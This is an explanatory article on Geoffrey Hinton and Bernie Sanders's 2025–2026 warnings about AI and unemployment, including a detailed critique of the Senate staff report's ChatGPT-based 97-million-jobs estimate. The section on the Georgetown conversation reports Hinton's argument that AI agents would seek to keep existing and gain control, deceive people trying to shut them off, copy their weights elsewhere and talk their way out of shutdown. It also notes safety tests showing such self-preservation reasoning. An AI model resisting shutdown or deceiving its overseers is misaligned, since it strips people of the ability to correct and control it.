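# Geoffrey Hinton and Bernie Sanders on AI and Jobs, 2025–2026

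## Who Hinton and Sanders are and when they appeared together

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. Bernie Sanders is a left-wing United States senator. Both have argued that AI companies are pursuing profit at workers' expense and that mass unemployment may follow. They discussed these concerns before an audience at Georgetown University in Washington on 18 November 2025. The business magazine Fortune reported the conversation in December 2025 and published an updated version in August 2026, so the date of the event is easy to get wrong.

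Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. Callaway (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton*, describes him as a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who pioneered neural networks. These are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An algorithm measures the error in the network's output, then works backward through the layers, adjusting the strength of each connection to make the next output slightly more accurate. Hinton helped develop and spread this method, called backpropagation, in the 1980s, when many AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. Google bought his company, DNNresearch, in 2013, and he worked at Google until May 2023. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he left because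 he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of the technology. In 2024 he and the physicist John Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Journalists usually call him the "godfather of AI", and some of his students founded companies such as OpenAI, as KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) mentions.

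Sanders, born in Brooklyn in 1941, has represented Vermont in Congress since 1991, first in the House and since 2007 in the Senate. He is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats and calls himself a democratic socialist. He ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020. He has worked on AI through the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where he was ranking member, the senior senator on the minority side, when he took up the subject in 2025. A ranking member has staff who can investigate and publish, but the chair comes from the majority and sets the agenda, so Sanders could publish reports and draft bills but could not move them through the committee. His staff's report on AI and jobs came out on 6 October 2025 and was announced in Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. By August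 2026 he had his own entry, TIME's *Bernie Sanders* (2026), in the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

Hinton's Nobel Prize for work on neural networks is a good reason to listen to him on what such systems can learn to do. It is a weaker reason to listen to him on how employers, wages and new industries will respond, which is mostly a question for economists. Sanders has argued about wages and ownership for decades but relies on others for his account of the technology. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he presents the Georgetown conversation more or less as a way to get Hinton's views while his own investigation went on.

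### The date of the conversation and the dates of the Fortune story

Hinton and Sanders appeared together on Tuesday 18 November 2025. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders had announced the discussion on 14 November in a press advisory, *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which set it for 6 p.m. on the 18th. A news story from Georgetown University's computer science department gives the same date, and Combs (2025), in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*, covered the event the next morning, placing it on "Tuesday". Only the host, the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service, gives a different date. Its recap, *AI* (2025), has "Tuesday, November 19th", which is a day off, since 19 November 2025 was a Wednesday.

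The Fortune story needs more care because Fortune published it twice. *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025) appeared on 4 December 2025, a little over two weeks after the conversation. Fortune published the piece again on 16 August 2026 as *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026). The August date is at the top of the page, under the author's name, but the December date appears only in the article's last line, which identifies it as a version of an earlier story.

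Almost nothing of substance changed between the two versions. Hinton's quotations from Georgetown are the same, including his remark that "massive unemployment" seems very likely to many people. The new headline left out Bill Gates, though his prediction stayed in the text. Most of the other edits made dates explicit, changing "a recent discussion" to "a November 2025 discussion" and "last year", for the Nobel Prize, to "in 2024". Fortune didn't hide the age of the remarks, which a careful reader will find in the third paragraph. But many people see only a headline and a date in a feed or search results, where the August version looks like fresh news. About seven hours after that version appeared, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates published Al Bayan's *«عراب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يحذر* (2026), just after midnight local time on 17 August. It cited Fortune and described Hinton's warnings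 as "new".

The edits also left unchanged some expressions of time that matter more than the ones they corrected. Fore quotes Hinton comparing prediction to driving in fog, where "we can see clearly for a year or two" but have no idea about ten years out. Hinton said this in November 2025, so his "year or two" ends between November 2026 and November 2027. A reader who counts from August 2026 would put those dates nine months too late. The same problem affects a forecast from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% "in the next two to three years". Counted from the original article, that means between late 2027 and late 2028, but in the August version the same words seem to mean 2028 or 2029.

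Fortune has redated at least one other Hinton story. Rogelberg's article is dated 21 March 2026 at the top and 15 August 2025 in its last line. The later version adds a passage about a cyberattack that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, months after Hinton gave the interview. In that interview, he said that short-term profits drive AI research for the companies' owners. Fore writes that he "previously" made what looks like the same remark to Fortune. If it is the same one, it was a year old when the August 2026 version of Fore's article came out.

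The date of the remarks matters because they are forecasts. If Hinton predicted mass unemployment in November 2025 and again in August 2026, he stuck to his view after nine more months of layoffs, hiring figures and new AI models. The republished article is no evidence that he did this, though he may well have done so elsewhere. He made his prediction to Sanders in November 2025, so data from after that date can count for or against it.

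News and web searches turn up no joint event with Hinton and Sanders in August 2026, and no post by Sanders about Hinton that month. They may still have met again, or Sanders may have repeated Hinton's warning in a passing mention on X, where posts are hard to search from outside the platform. On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause in AI development, but the scientist he quoted by name was Yoshua Bengio. On 30 August he posted in support of a warning about jobs from Bill Gates, which Benzinga covered in *Bernie Sanders Says Bill Gates Is Right About AI Posing 'Grave Threat'* (2026). Sanders has cited Hinton on X, and Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) covers one such post, but it dates from the spring, when he was hosting a panel of American and Chinese AI scientists at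 the Capitol.

Hinton and Sanders next appeared together at a private Senate briefing on 16 September 2026. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) announced it six days earlier and listed Hinton among the speakers. KUAR later published a photograph of him talking to journalists after he addressed the senators.

### Timeline, October 2025 to October 2026

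"By" marks an event whose press report has a firmer date than the event itself.

- 6 October 2025: Sanders releases his staff's report on AI and jobs.
- 31 October 2025: Hinton discusses job replacement on Bloomberg TV, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- 18 November 2025: Hinton and Sanders hold their public conversation at Georgetown.
- 4 December 2025: Fortune reports the conversation.
- 28 December 2025: CNN's *State of the Union* features both men, according to The Washington Times (2025).
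- 20 February 2026: Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna take students' questions at Stanford University.
- 25 February 2026: Sanders promises a data center bill in a Senate speech, covered by Finviz (2026).
- Spring 2026: Sanders hosts American and Chinese AI scientists at the Capitol.
- 10 August 2026: Sanders writes to three AI chief executives.
- 16 August 2026: Fortune publishes the updated version of its December story.
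- 3 September 2026: Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence, the news in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).
- By 15 September 2026: Sanders and Steve Bannon speak at the same Washington conference, the occasion for Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026).
- 16 September 2026: Hinton addresses the Senate briefing that Sanders convened.
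- By 23 September 2026: Sanders speaks at Riverside Church in New York, according to Puri (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could 'Eliminate Tens of Millions of Jobs'*.
- By 16 October 2026: Hinton joins 400 scientists in calling for a global AI containment body, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

### Exposure, displacement and mass unemployment

Arguments about AI and jobs often go wrong because people use one number for several different things. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Suppose software can do half of an accountant's tasks, such as matching invoices to payments and filling in routine tax forms, while she still has to meet clients and decide doubtful cases. Her occupation's exposure is then 50%, but that doesn't mean half of all accountants, or any of them, will lose their jobs.

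Displacement is the loss of a job, or of part of its tasks, because a machine does the work more cheaply. How much displacement follows from a given exposure depends on things that have little to do with the software. Imagine a firm with ten accountants who each work 40 hours a week. Software takes over 200 of their 400 weekly hours, so their exposure is 50%. If the firm has no more work than before, five people can do the rest, and the other five may lose their jobs. But if the firm cuts its prices and gets twice as many clients, the human share of the work returns to 400 hours and all ten accountants stay, though each has lost her old routine tasks to the software.

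Even the worse of these outcomes isn't yet mass unemployment, which means joblessness far above normal levels that lasts because displaced workers can't find comparable work. If another firm hires the five accountants next month, they will have been out of work only briefly. They become part of mass unemployment if the other firms have all bought the same software and it has also replaced the office jobs they might have moved into. Even a very high unemployment rate doesn't qualify unless it lasts. The American rate reached 14.8% in April 2020 but was below 7% by the end of that year, because many of the people who had lost work in the pandemic had jobs to go back to.

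Combs reported that Hinton told the Georgetown audience that people who lose their jobs to AI "won't have other jobs to go to", because an AI as smart as a person could do the next job too. A high exposure figure for accountants can't establish this claim, which is about where displaced workers can go. The forecast is also hard to score because Hinton gives no unemployment rate at which it would count as fulfilled. Sanders's office warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade. That is a claim about displacement, so its worth depends on whether the estimate behind it measured lost jobs or only exposed ones.

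Hinton and Sanders should not be treated as holding a single position, because a claim in a given report, speech or bill may belong to only one of them. Kenny Ahmed, a doctoral student who had dinner with both men after the event, told Georgetown University that he had seen Hinton "join forces" with Sanders to push for policies that protect working people. But Hinton can expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates without favoring a robot tax (a tax on companies that replace workers with machines) or a public stake in OpenAI. Sanders could be right about who collects the profits even if most displaced workers find new jobs. Hinton also influences Sanders on matters other than employment. Common Dreams reports that Sanders cited Hinton on the danger that superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence across nearly all tasks, could wipe out humanity.

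## The Senate staff report that put 100 million jobs at risk

The warning about nearly 100 million jobs comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a 25-page report by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The staff wrote it on Sanders's instructions, and the Republican majority had no part in it. They estimated that 97 million jobs would be lost over ten years, after asking an OpenAI model which tasks in each American occupation machines could take over.

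### How the staff reached 97 million

The staff started with O*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor that breaks occupations down into tasks. It lists 867 occupations and gives detailed tasks for 774 of them, for a total of 15,638 tasks. O*NET classes 11,905 of these as core to the job and 3,733 as supplemental. The staff left out some military and creative jobs.

They then had the model, GPT-4.1, sort every task by whether AI could not automate it, could automate it with a human in the loop (a person who supervises or steps in), could automate it partially, or could automate it fully within the next ten years. The question also covered robots and other automated machines, so warehouse laborers and janitors, whose work a chatbot could not do, ranked near the top of the results.

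The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced and multiplied it by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 employment figure for that occupation. The total across all occupations was 97 million.

The report doesn't give a formula for the conversion or list how many points each category earned, and these choices can greatly change the result. For example, an occupation might have four core tasks and two supplemental ones, with each core task counting twice as much as a supplemental one. Suppose GPT-4.1 rates one core task as fully automatable, two as partially automatable and one as impossible to automate, and rates both supplemental tasks as fully automatable. If partially automatable tasks earn half credit, the occupation scores 60%. If they earn nothing,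 it scores 40%. In an occupation of a million people, that is a difference of 200,000 jobs.

The staff listed both the share and the number of jobs for 20 occupations, so dividing the number by the share gives the approximate employment figure they used. The table shows this figure for six of the occupations, along with the result of halving the share.

| Occupation | Share replaced | Jobs replaced | Implied employment, 2023 | Jobs replaced at half the share |
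|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | 3,310,372 | 3.72 million | 1.66 million |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 2,462,167 | 2.97 million | 1.23 million |
| Accountants and auditors | 64% | 992,214 | 1.55 million | 0.50 million |
| Software developers | 54% | 920,265 | 1.70 million | 0.46 million |
| Heavy truck drivers | 47% | 1,031,940 | 2.20 million | 0.52 million |
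| Registered nurses | 40% | 1,309,563 | 3.27 million | 0.65 million |

In the fast-food row, multiplying about 3.72 million people by 89% gives 3.31 million lost jobs, while a share of 44.5% would give 1.66 million. Nothing else in the method offsets a high share, so halving every share would cut the total from 97 million to 48.5 million.

The 20 occupations listed in the report add up to only 32.3 million jobs. The other two-thirds of the total comes from about 750 occupations whose figures the staff didn't publish, so outsiders can't check them.

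Two of the printed rows look wrong. The figures for home health aides (40%, or 1,574,601 jobs) and personal care aides (25%, or 973,098 jobs) each imply an occupation of about 3.9 million people. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one figure for both groups together, which was just under 4 million in 2023. The staff seem to have used it twice, which would add between 1 and 1.6 million jobs that don't exist. That is less than 2% of the total, so the result hardly changes.

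### Whether a language model can estimate job loss

Most critics began with the report's use of ChatGPT. Sullivan (2025), in *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years*, thought it unlikely that the chatbot could reliably assess AI's effect on work today, let alone in a decade. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, uploaded the report to ChatGPT, asked whether its method was sound and got a harsh assessment, though that assessment may be no more reliable than ChatGPT's job estimates.

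The serious problem is that GPT-4.1 has no information about 2035. It produces likely text based on what people have already written, including years of articles about which jobs robots will take, so its ratings are probably something like an average of existing opinion. The staff couldn't test the ratings against the future, but they could have asked the model the same questions several times or compared a sample of its answers with those of human raters. They describe no such test. One might have found more inconsistencies like that between the two groups of aides, who both help elderly and disabled people at home and do much of the same work, yet came out at 40% and 25%. Some ratings may also be too low, because GPT-4.1 may have underestimated what the much stronger models released since then would be able to do.

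The staff used an existing technique and cite *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. Eloundou's team also rated O*NET tasks, but they used human raters as well as a language model and followed a written rule that counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took, with no loss of quality. Three days after the staff report came out, the sociologist Schor (2025) summarized the study's results at a HELP committee hearing. Language models could affect more than half of the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs, and with later technology this share would grow to 46%.

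Eloundou's team measured only exposure, while the staff used a similar kind of score to estimate how many people would be out of work. The two results look alike because the staff's 97 million jobs are about 57% of a workforce of 170 million.

### From automated tasks to lost jobs

Pethokoukis objected to this conversion. As he read the report, the staff assumed that if machines could do 60 to 70% of a job's tasks, 60 to 70% of the workers would lose their jobs. He added that the method was fuzzy and that he might have misread it. Without the formula, we can't tell how closely the share of tasks matches the share of workers, but the staff did turn a score for tasks directly into a percentage of employees. They made no allowance for cases like the accounting firm that found more clients and kept all its staff. Sullivan pointed out that a task that takes only 10% of a worker's time may resist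 automation and save the whole job. The method can't account for this, because the only weighting the staff describe is between core and supplemental tasks, which isn't based on hours.

The model also leaves out cost. Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, noted that it barely accounts for the trade-offs firms face when they adopt new technology. A restaurant chain won't buy a burger-assembling robot that costs more than the workers it would replace. Rinehart, who writes for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, also pointed out that a small change in method once cut estimates of job loss from 47% to 9%.

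The 47% comes from a well-known study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which is also the main precedent in ITIF's *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025). ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. It reports that employment of insurance underwriters, whom Frey and Osborne had placed at the top of their risk list, grew by 16.4% from 2013 to the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom of the list, fell by 8.9%. Both results run strongly against the ranking, but two occupations out of hundreds can't settle how good the list was. ITIF is also wrong to say that Frey and Osborne "predicted the loss" of 47% of jobs. They classed those jobs as being at high risk of automation. ITIF also says that the Senate staff used a ranking of the tasks' complexity, but they used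 O*NET's lists of tasks.

ITIF has a stronger case about new jobs. The 97 million is a gross figure, because the staff subtracted nothing for jobs that AI might create or for jobs that might grow elsewhere once companies and customers had spent their savings. ITIF calls this the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. The staff anticipated the objection, writing that a factory worker can't be told to learn to code "if artificial labor also takes the coding job". Hinton made a similar point to the Georgetown audience six weeks later. The staff also cited research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that from 1987 to 2016 automation displaced more labor than new kinds of work brought back. ITIF answers that technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850, and that unemployment mostly failed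 to rise because workers moved into existing occupations such as teaching and nursing.

The two sides disagree about whether the occupations that absorbed displaced workers in the past will still need people. The staff may be right, but they made this argument only in the text and left it out of the calculation, so the total would be the same even if they were wrong.

Several critics compared the total with ordinary turnover. Rinehart put normal job separations at 480 to 720 million over a decade, which makes 100 million look modest. But that comparison understates the loss, because separations include people who quit and are replaced in the same job. Pethokoukis offers a better comparison: employers eliminate nearly 2 million jobs a month and typically create more. The staff's total works out at about 810,000 a month, which would raise job destruction by some 40% for ten years. An economy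 could perhaps absorb this if hiring kept up, but it would be a severe shock. There was little sign of such a shock by July 2026. A Federal Reserve staff note that month, which Palagashvili cited in Senate testimony, found the data more consistent with a buildout of AI than with broad displacement.

### Company statements, profits and wages

The estimate takes up about two of the report's 25 pages. Much of the rest is about companies, and some of it is better evidence of what employers intend than any rating by GPT-4.1. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce within a few years. JPMorgan Chase expected headcount in its operations team to fall by about 10% over five years or so, even as the business grew by more than 25%. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, listed "no workers compensation" as an advantage in a presentation to investors,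 and its competitor Kodiak presented the rise in drivers' wages as a problem.

Other entries are weaker. The summary quotes UnitedHealth Group as expecting that AI "will direct over half of our calls". In the full sentence, which the staff printed in a table later in the report, AI directs the calls "to the best resource". This describes call routing, and the resource may well be a person. The summary also omits Jassy's remarks that Amazon would need more people for other types of jobs and that the long-run balance was hard to know. The staff set statements like these beside each company's layoffs, as if AI explained the cuts, but most of Amazon's 27,000 cuts came in late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old.

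The staff also collected outside forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. Goldman Sachs estimated that 300 million jobs were at stake worldwide. ITIF calculates that this is less than 10% of all jobs, a far smaller share than the 57% the staff estimated for the United States.

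Critics on the left disliked that these forecasts aligned Sanders with the AI industry. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, supports most of his proposals but complains that the staff quoted Amodei, Elon Musk and the consultancy McKinsey uncritically and interviewed no workers. Her charge that they used no real data goes too far, since the task lists and employment figures are real. Her point about workers is a good one, because people who do a job know which of its tasks go wrong when nobody is there, and a list of task descriptions doesn't show this. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, cites the 97 million figure as a sign that even politicians hostile to the industry have accepted its claim that transformation is imminent.

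The report opens with a chart of profits and pay. Since 1973, productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. ITIF objects that the staff compared total profits with average wages. This does exaggerate the gap, because total profits grow as the economy adds workers and an average wage doesn't. But ITIF's own figure, a 649% rise in total wages between 1982 and 2025, must include inflation, because the whole American economy grew less than fourfold in those years after inflation. It therefore can't be compared with the staff's figures. These numbers concern who has gained from past growth, which is what Sanders's proposals for profit sharing and a robot tax are about, and they aren't evidence that 97 million jobs will be lost.

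### How the number traveled

The number's source was easy to find on the first day. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) called the work a "ChatGPT-based analysis", and the press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office credited a "ChatGPT-based model". The release gave the total as "up to 97 million", which sounds like a ceiling. That same morning, Sanders wrote in a Fox News op-ed, *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, that he feared the total might be an underestimate. He presented the shares for nurses, truck drivers, accountants, teaching assistants and fast-food workers as his report's findings and didn't mention ChatGPT.

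Most journalists mentioned ChatGPT's role, but often below a headline that made the number sound firmer. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* attributed the number to a "Senate report" in the headline and explained ChatGPT's role in the text. The Daily Beast's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs* overstated the total in its headline but correctly gave it as nearly 100 million in the text. Fore (2025), in *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone*, mentioned ChatGPT only near the end.

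Sanders continued to cite the figure without mentioning ChatGPT's role. His office's advisory for the Georgetown event with Hinton gave the figure without this information, as did his December op-ed for the *Guardian*, which included both the occupation shares and Hinton's warning that AI will become smarter than humans. On 25 February 2026, he told the Senate that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million jobs, citing what he called a "well-researched report". The speech, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), does not mention ChatGPT either.

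Sanders's office doesn't seem to have answered the critics in public. Fore asked Sanders for comment in October 2025 and printed none. The closest thing to a reply is in the report itself, where the staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis had all the limitations of ChatGPT. They called the result "one potential future", in which corporations push ahead aggressively. These caveats are fair, and critics would have had much less to complain about if Sanders had repeated them along with the 100 million figure.

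Sanders has also made his case without the 100 million figure. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a Senate bill he drafted in March, quotes Musk, Amodei and Hinton in its opening findings but leaves out the staff's estimate. He wrote in a later *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, that AI could displace "tens of millions of workers". In an op-ed for Fox News, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he instead cited a Stanford study of young workers' employment. He may have doubted the estimate, or he may have found the other evidence more persuasive.

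In the August 2026 version of his article on the Georgetown conversation, Fore still followed Hinton's forecast with the staff's total, which he described as "based partly on estimates generated by ChatGPT". Hinton had no part in producing that total. It covers ten years, and he thinks no one can see clearly more than a year or two ahead.

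## The Georgetown conversation of November 2025

Hinton made his remark about seeing only a year or two ahead on the evening of 18 November 2025, when Sanders interviewed him in Georgetown University's Gaston Hall. The Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service hosted the event, titled "AI: The Promise and the Peril". Higgins (2025), in *What I Learned From Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton’s Conversation on AI*, recalls a line of students that wound through the building and out of the door. Anyone could watch the stream on Sanders's social media accounts, but only members of the Georgetown community could ask questions.

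No full transcript seems to be in print. *Can AI and Society As We Know It Coexist?* (2025), a post on the conservative commentary site Hot Air, quotes two long exchanges word for word, and reporters quoted much of the rest. The video lasts an hour and 12 minutes, according to *January 25 Program*, a screening notice from the humanist group NJHN.

Sanders opened with a short speech, complaining that Congress and the media hardly discussed AI and admitting that he didn't have all the answers. He then asked Hinton questions and added his own comments. They seem to have started with daily life and jobs and moved on to companionship, robot armies and the danger of losing control of AI. Students asked the last questions, including some about healthcare that had little to do with the subject. Sanders finished with a show of hands, and Hinton made closing remarks.

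### Jobs and the motives of AI companies

The forecasts about jobs were mostly Hinton's. He contrasted AI with earlier technologies, after which displaced workers could usually find other work.

Reporters punctuated Hinton's remarks about AI in two ways that give them different meanings. Combs has Hinton saying that people who lose their jobs won't have others to go to "if AI gets as smart as people or smarter". Higgins puts a full stop before the "if", so Hinton says unconditionally that displaced workers won't find jobs, and the condition applies to his next sentence, about AI doing any job they might try. The Hoya, a Georgetown student newspaper, printed only the unconditional claim. Combs's version is probably closer to what Hinton meant, since he thought these workers would have nowhere to go because AI would become smarter.

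Hinton's example was call centers, where companies could replace low-paid workers with little training with cheaper, more capable AI. This part of his case relied least on prediction. A week later, Landymore objected in *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society* that many attempts to replace workers with AI agents had failed embarrassingly, including in customer support. That was a fair point in November 2025, but agents have improved so much since then that those failures are a poor guide to what they can do now. A bigger problem is that the example covers only the loss of the old job, and Hinton's argument also depends on the search for a new one.

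Hinton accepted that AI would create some new jobs, but Fore reports that he expected it to eliminate far more. He also said AI companies were counting on replacing workers to earn back their investments.

Sanders asked Hinton whether Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison worried about mass unemployment. "They should be but I don't think they are," Hinton answered, according to Combs. He thought many of them hadn't taken in that unpaid workers can't buy their products, or considered how much social disruption very high unemployment would cause. Sanders's own answer was that these men wanted even more wealth and power.

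Hinton was accusing the billionaires of being short-sighted, while Sanders was questioning their motives. If Hinton is right, understanding the consequences better would give them selfish reasons to be careful. In Sanders's view, explaining the consequences to them would achieve little, so the public has to take some of the control away. The same difference came up on 28 December, when CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) interviewed the two men separately. Hinton distinguished between companies, saying that Meta had always cared more about profit than safety, that OpenAI had drifted that way, and that Anthropic was probably the most concerned with safety, though it wanted a profit too. Sanders spoke of the investors as a single group of the richest people in the world.

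At Georgetown, Sanders did most of the talking about inequality. He said that the United States had never been so unequal, that AI would make this worse, and that rich countries would have tools that poor countries might never get. He also listed things AI could do under what he called a rational system, such as personalizing education and widening access to healthcare. He doubted that the investors had this in mind, and The Georgetown Voice took its headline, *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025), from that remark. Sanders cared less about whether AI is good or bad than about "who controls it and who benefits from it".

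Hinton came closest to Sanders's politics in his closing remarks. The Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service paraphrased him as wanting a political system that could put human flourishing before short-term profit. Press reports quote no proposal from him that evening about taxes or ownership.

### Companionship, education, deepfakes and robot armies

Both men worried about people relying on chatbots for companionship, according to The Georgetown Voice, which doesn't quote either of them on this. Hinton was fairly relaxed about AI in education and compared it to a pocket calculator. He said that a student who uses it can still think critically or can "dump everything on the AI", which he called terrible. He wanted universities to teach students to use AI well instead of trying to keep it out.

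One student asked what policymakers should do during elections about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. Hinton doubted that software could keep detecting them reliably. Forgers can use a good detector to train a better forgery program. He preferred methods that establish where a video came from and what he called inoculation. This means showing voters clearly labeled fakes before an election so that they are more suspicious of unlabeled ones later.

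His answer about war was gloomier. Governments hesitate to invade other countries partly because voters object when soldiers die, and an army of robots would remove that restraint. NextShark's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of AI’s dangers* quotes him as saying that this would make it easier for rich countries to invade "little countries like Granada". He presumably meant Grenada, the Caribbean island that the United States invaded in 1983. The example is slightly odd, because that invasion went ahead with human soldiers. The argument seems stronger for long wars, in which mounting deaths turn the public against the fighting.

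### From subgoals to an AI that resists being switched off

Sanders raised the subject of losing control of AI with the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which HAL, a spaceship's computer, stops obeying the crew. He asked whether this was a real concern, how likely it was and what to do about it. Hinton replied that he had gone public in 2023 to say that it wasn't science fiction, and that nearly all real experts expected AI to become smarter than people. He then gave an argument in several steps, which Hot Air transcribed.

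He started with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. An agent must be able to set its own subgoals, the smaller aims that lead to a larger one. Someone who wants to go to Europe, for example, first needs to get to an airport, and can work on that without thinking about what to do in Europe.

Some subgoals are useful for almost any task. An agent can't finish its work if it no longer exists, so a smart one will figure out that it should keep existing. It will also seek more control, because control helps it do what people have asked. Hinton compared this to politicians who start out wanting to do good, find they need power to do it, and end up focusing on getting power. By this reasoning, an AI could become dangerous without hating anyone or fearing death.

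Hinton said people could not turn such an AI off, because he expected AI to become much more persuasive than any person. Just by talking, it could convince whoever was about to switch it off that this would be a terrible mistake. He pointed out that someone who wants to invade the Capitol can persuade others to do it without going there. Sanders paused, then said, "Um, okay."

Hinton described two parts of this as things that had already happened. He said AIs had tried to deceive people who wanted to turn them off, and would try to copy their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, to other computers. He also said AI was already about as persuasive as a person in an argument. He predicted that AI would become smarter than people, keep seeking control, become far more persuasive and talk its way out of a shutdown. The Hoya accidentally left the deception out of its version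 of the quotation, so Hinton seems to be reporting only that people have tried to turn AIs off.

The best-known cases of deception and self-copying by AI models up to then came from safety tests in which researchers let a model discover that someone planned to replace it. Those tests showed that a model could reason its way to self-preservation when the situation encouraged it, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

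The persuasion step is the weakest. An AI can talk someone out of flipping a switch only if that person listens to it, and a company could give the switch to people who never communicate with the AI. The crowd at the Capitol in 2021 was also eager to believe what it heard, whereas an engineer told to shut down a system should be harder to convince. An AI that had already copied itself elsewhere would be a more serious problem, since nobody could stop it with one switch, but that danger comes from copying, and Hinton based his conclusion on persuasion. He also never got to Sanders's last question, about what to do.

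Hinton has kept using the argument. In September 2026 he said that an AI might derive subgoals that make it "want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). This goes further than what he told Sanders about HAL, where the AI wanted control and resisted shutdown.

### The fog and the forecast of mass unemployment

Hinton warned the audience more than once against trusting predictions. He compared predicting the future to speeding down a freeway while looking in the rear-view mirror, because we only have data about the past. He said that ten or fifteen years earlier, he and other believers in neural networks would have predicted that today's chatbots were 30 to 50 years away. He concluded that whatever we have in ten years won't be what we expected.

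Hinton's second comparison was to fog, in which a driver can see clearly for 100 yards but sees nothing at 200. It adds the idea that visibility ends suddenly, so a forecast for ten years ahead is much less reliable than one for next year. Hinton also used the comparison in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*.

In the same conversation, Hinton said that mass unemployment seems "very likely to a large number of people". Fore took this as an endorsement of predictions by Bill Gates and Elon Musk, including Musk's that in less than 20 years most people won't have to work at all. But Hinton was describing what many people think. He clearly leans the same way, but in that remark he gave no date and didn't say that most people would give up work. Hot Air was more careful, writing that Hinton found some of the predictions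 at least plausible.

Hinton can believe that the future is hard to predict and still make a forecast, if the forecast is about where things are heading and leaves the date open. An engineer may be sure that a neglected bridge will eventually fail without knowing the year. Similarly, Hinton and his colleagues expected machines that could converse but were wrong about when they would arrive.

Unemployment is harder to foresee than chatbots because it depends on employers, customers and governments as well as on the technology, and all of these are hard to predict. If the future usually surprises us, the widespread expectation of mass unemployment might also turn out to be wrong. "Very likely" therefore seems too strong for anything more than a couple of years away. This uncertainty doesn't weaken the claim that if AI can do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, displaced workers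 will have nowhere to go, but it does make it hard to know when, or whether, AI will reach that point.

Hinton doesn't always keep to his own limit on how far ahead we can see clearly. He told CNN that the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months or so, and that coding projects had gone from a minute's work to an hour's. In a few years, he said, AI would complete software projects that take months, and very few people would be needed for them. At that rate, getting from one hour to two months of full-time work, about 320 hours, takes a little over eight doublings, or nearly five years, which is far past his limit. AI has improved faster than this since he spoke, so he may have been too cautious about the technology, but faster progress doesn't show whether he was right about the jobs.

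### The show of hands and the students' reactions

At the end, Sanders asked the students to raise their hands if AI was a positive force in their own lives, and many did. He then asked who was worried about its impact, and almost every hand went up. Sanders linked this to the working-class audiences he meets around the country, who he said overwhelmingly fear for their jobs. But he had asked the students about AI's impact in general, after they had spent an hour hearing about robot armies and machines that can't be switched off, so their worry may not have been about jobs.

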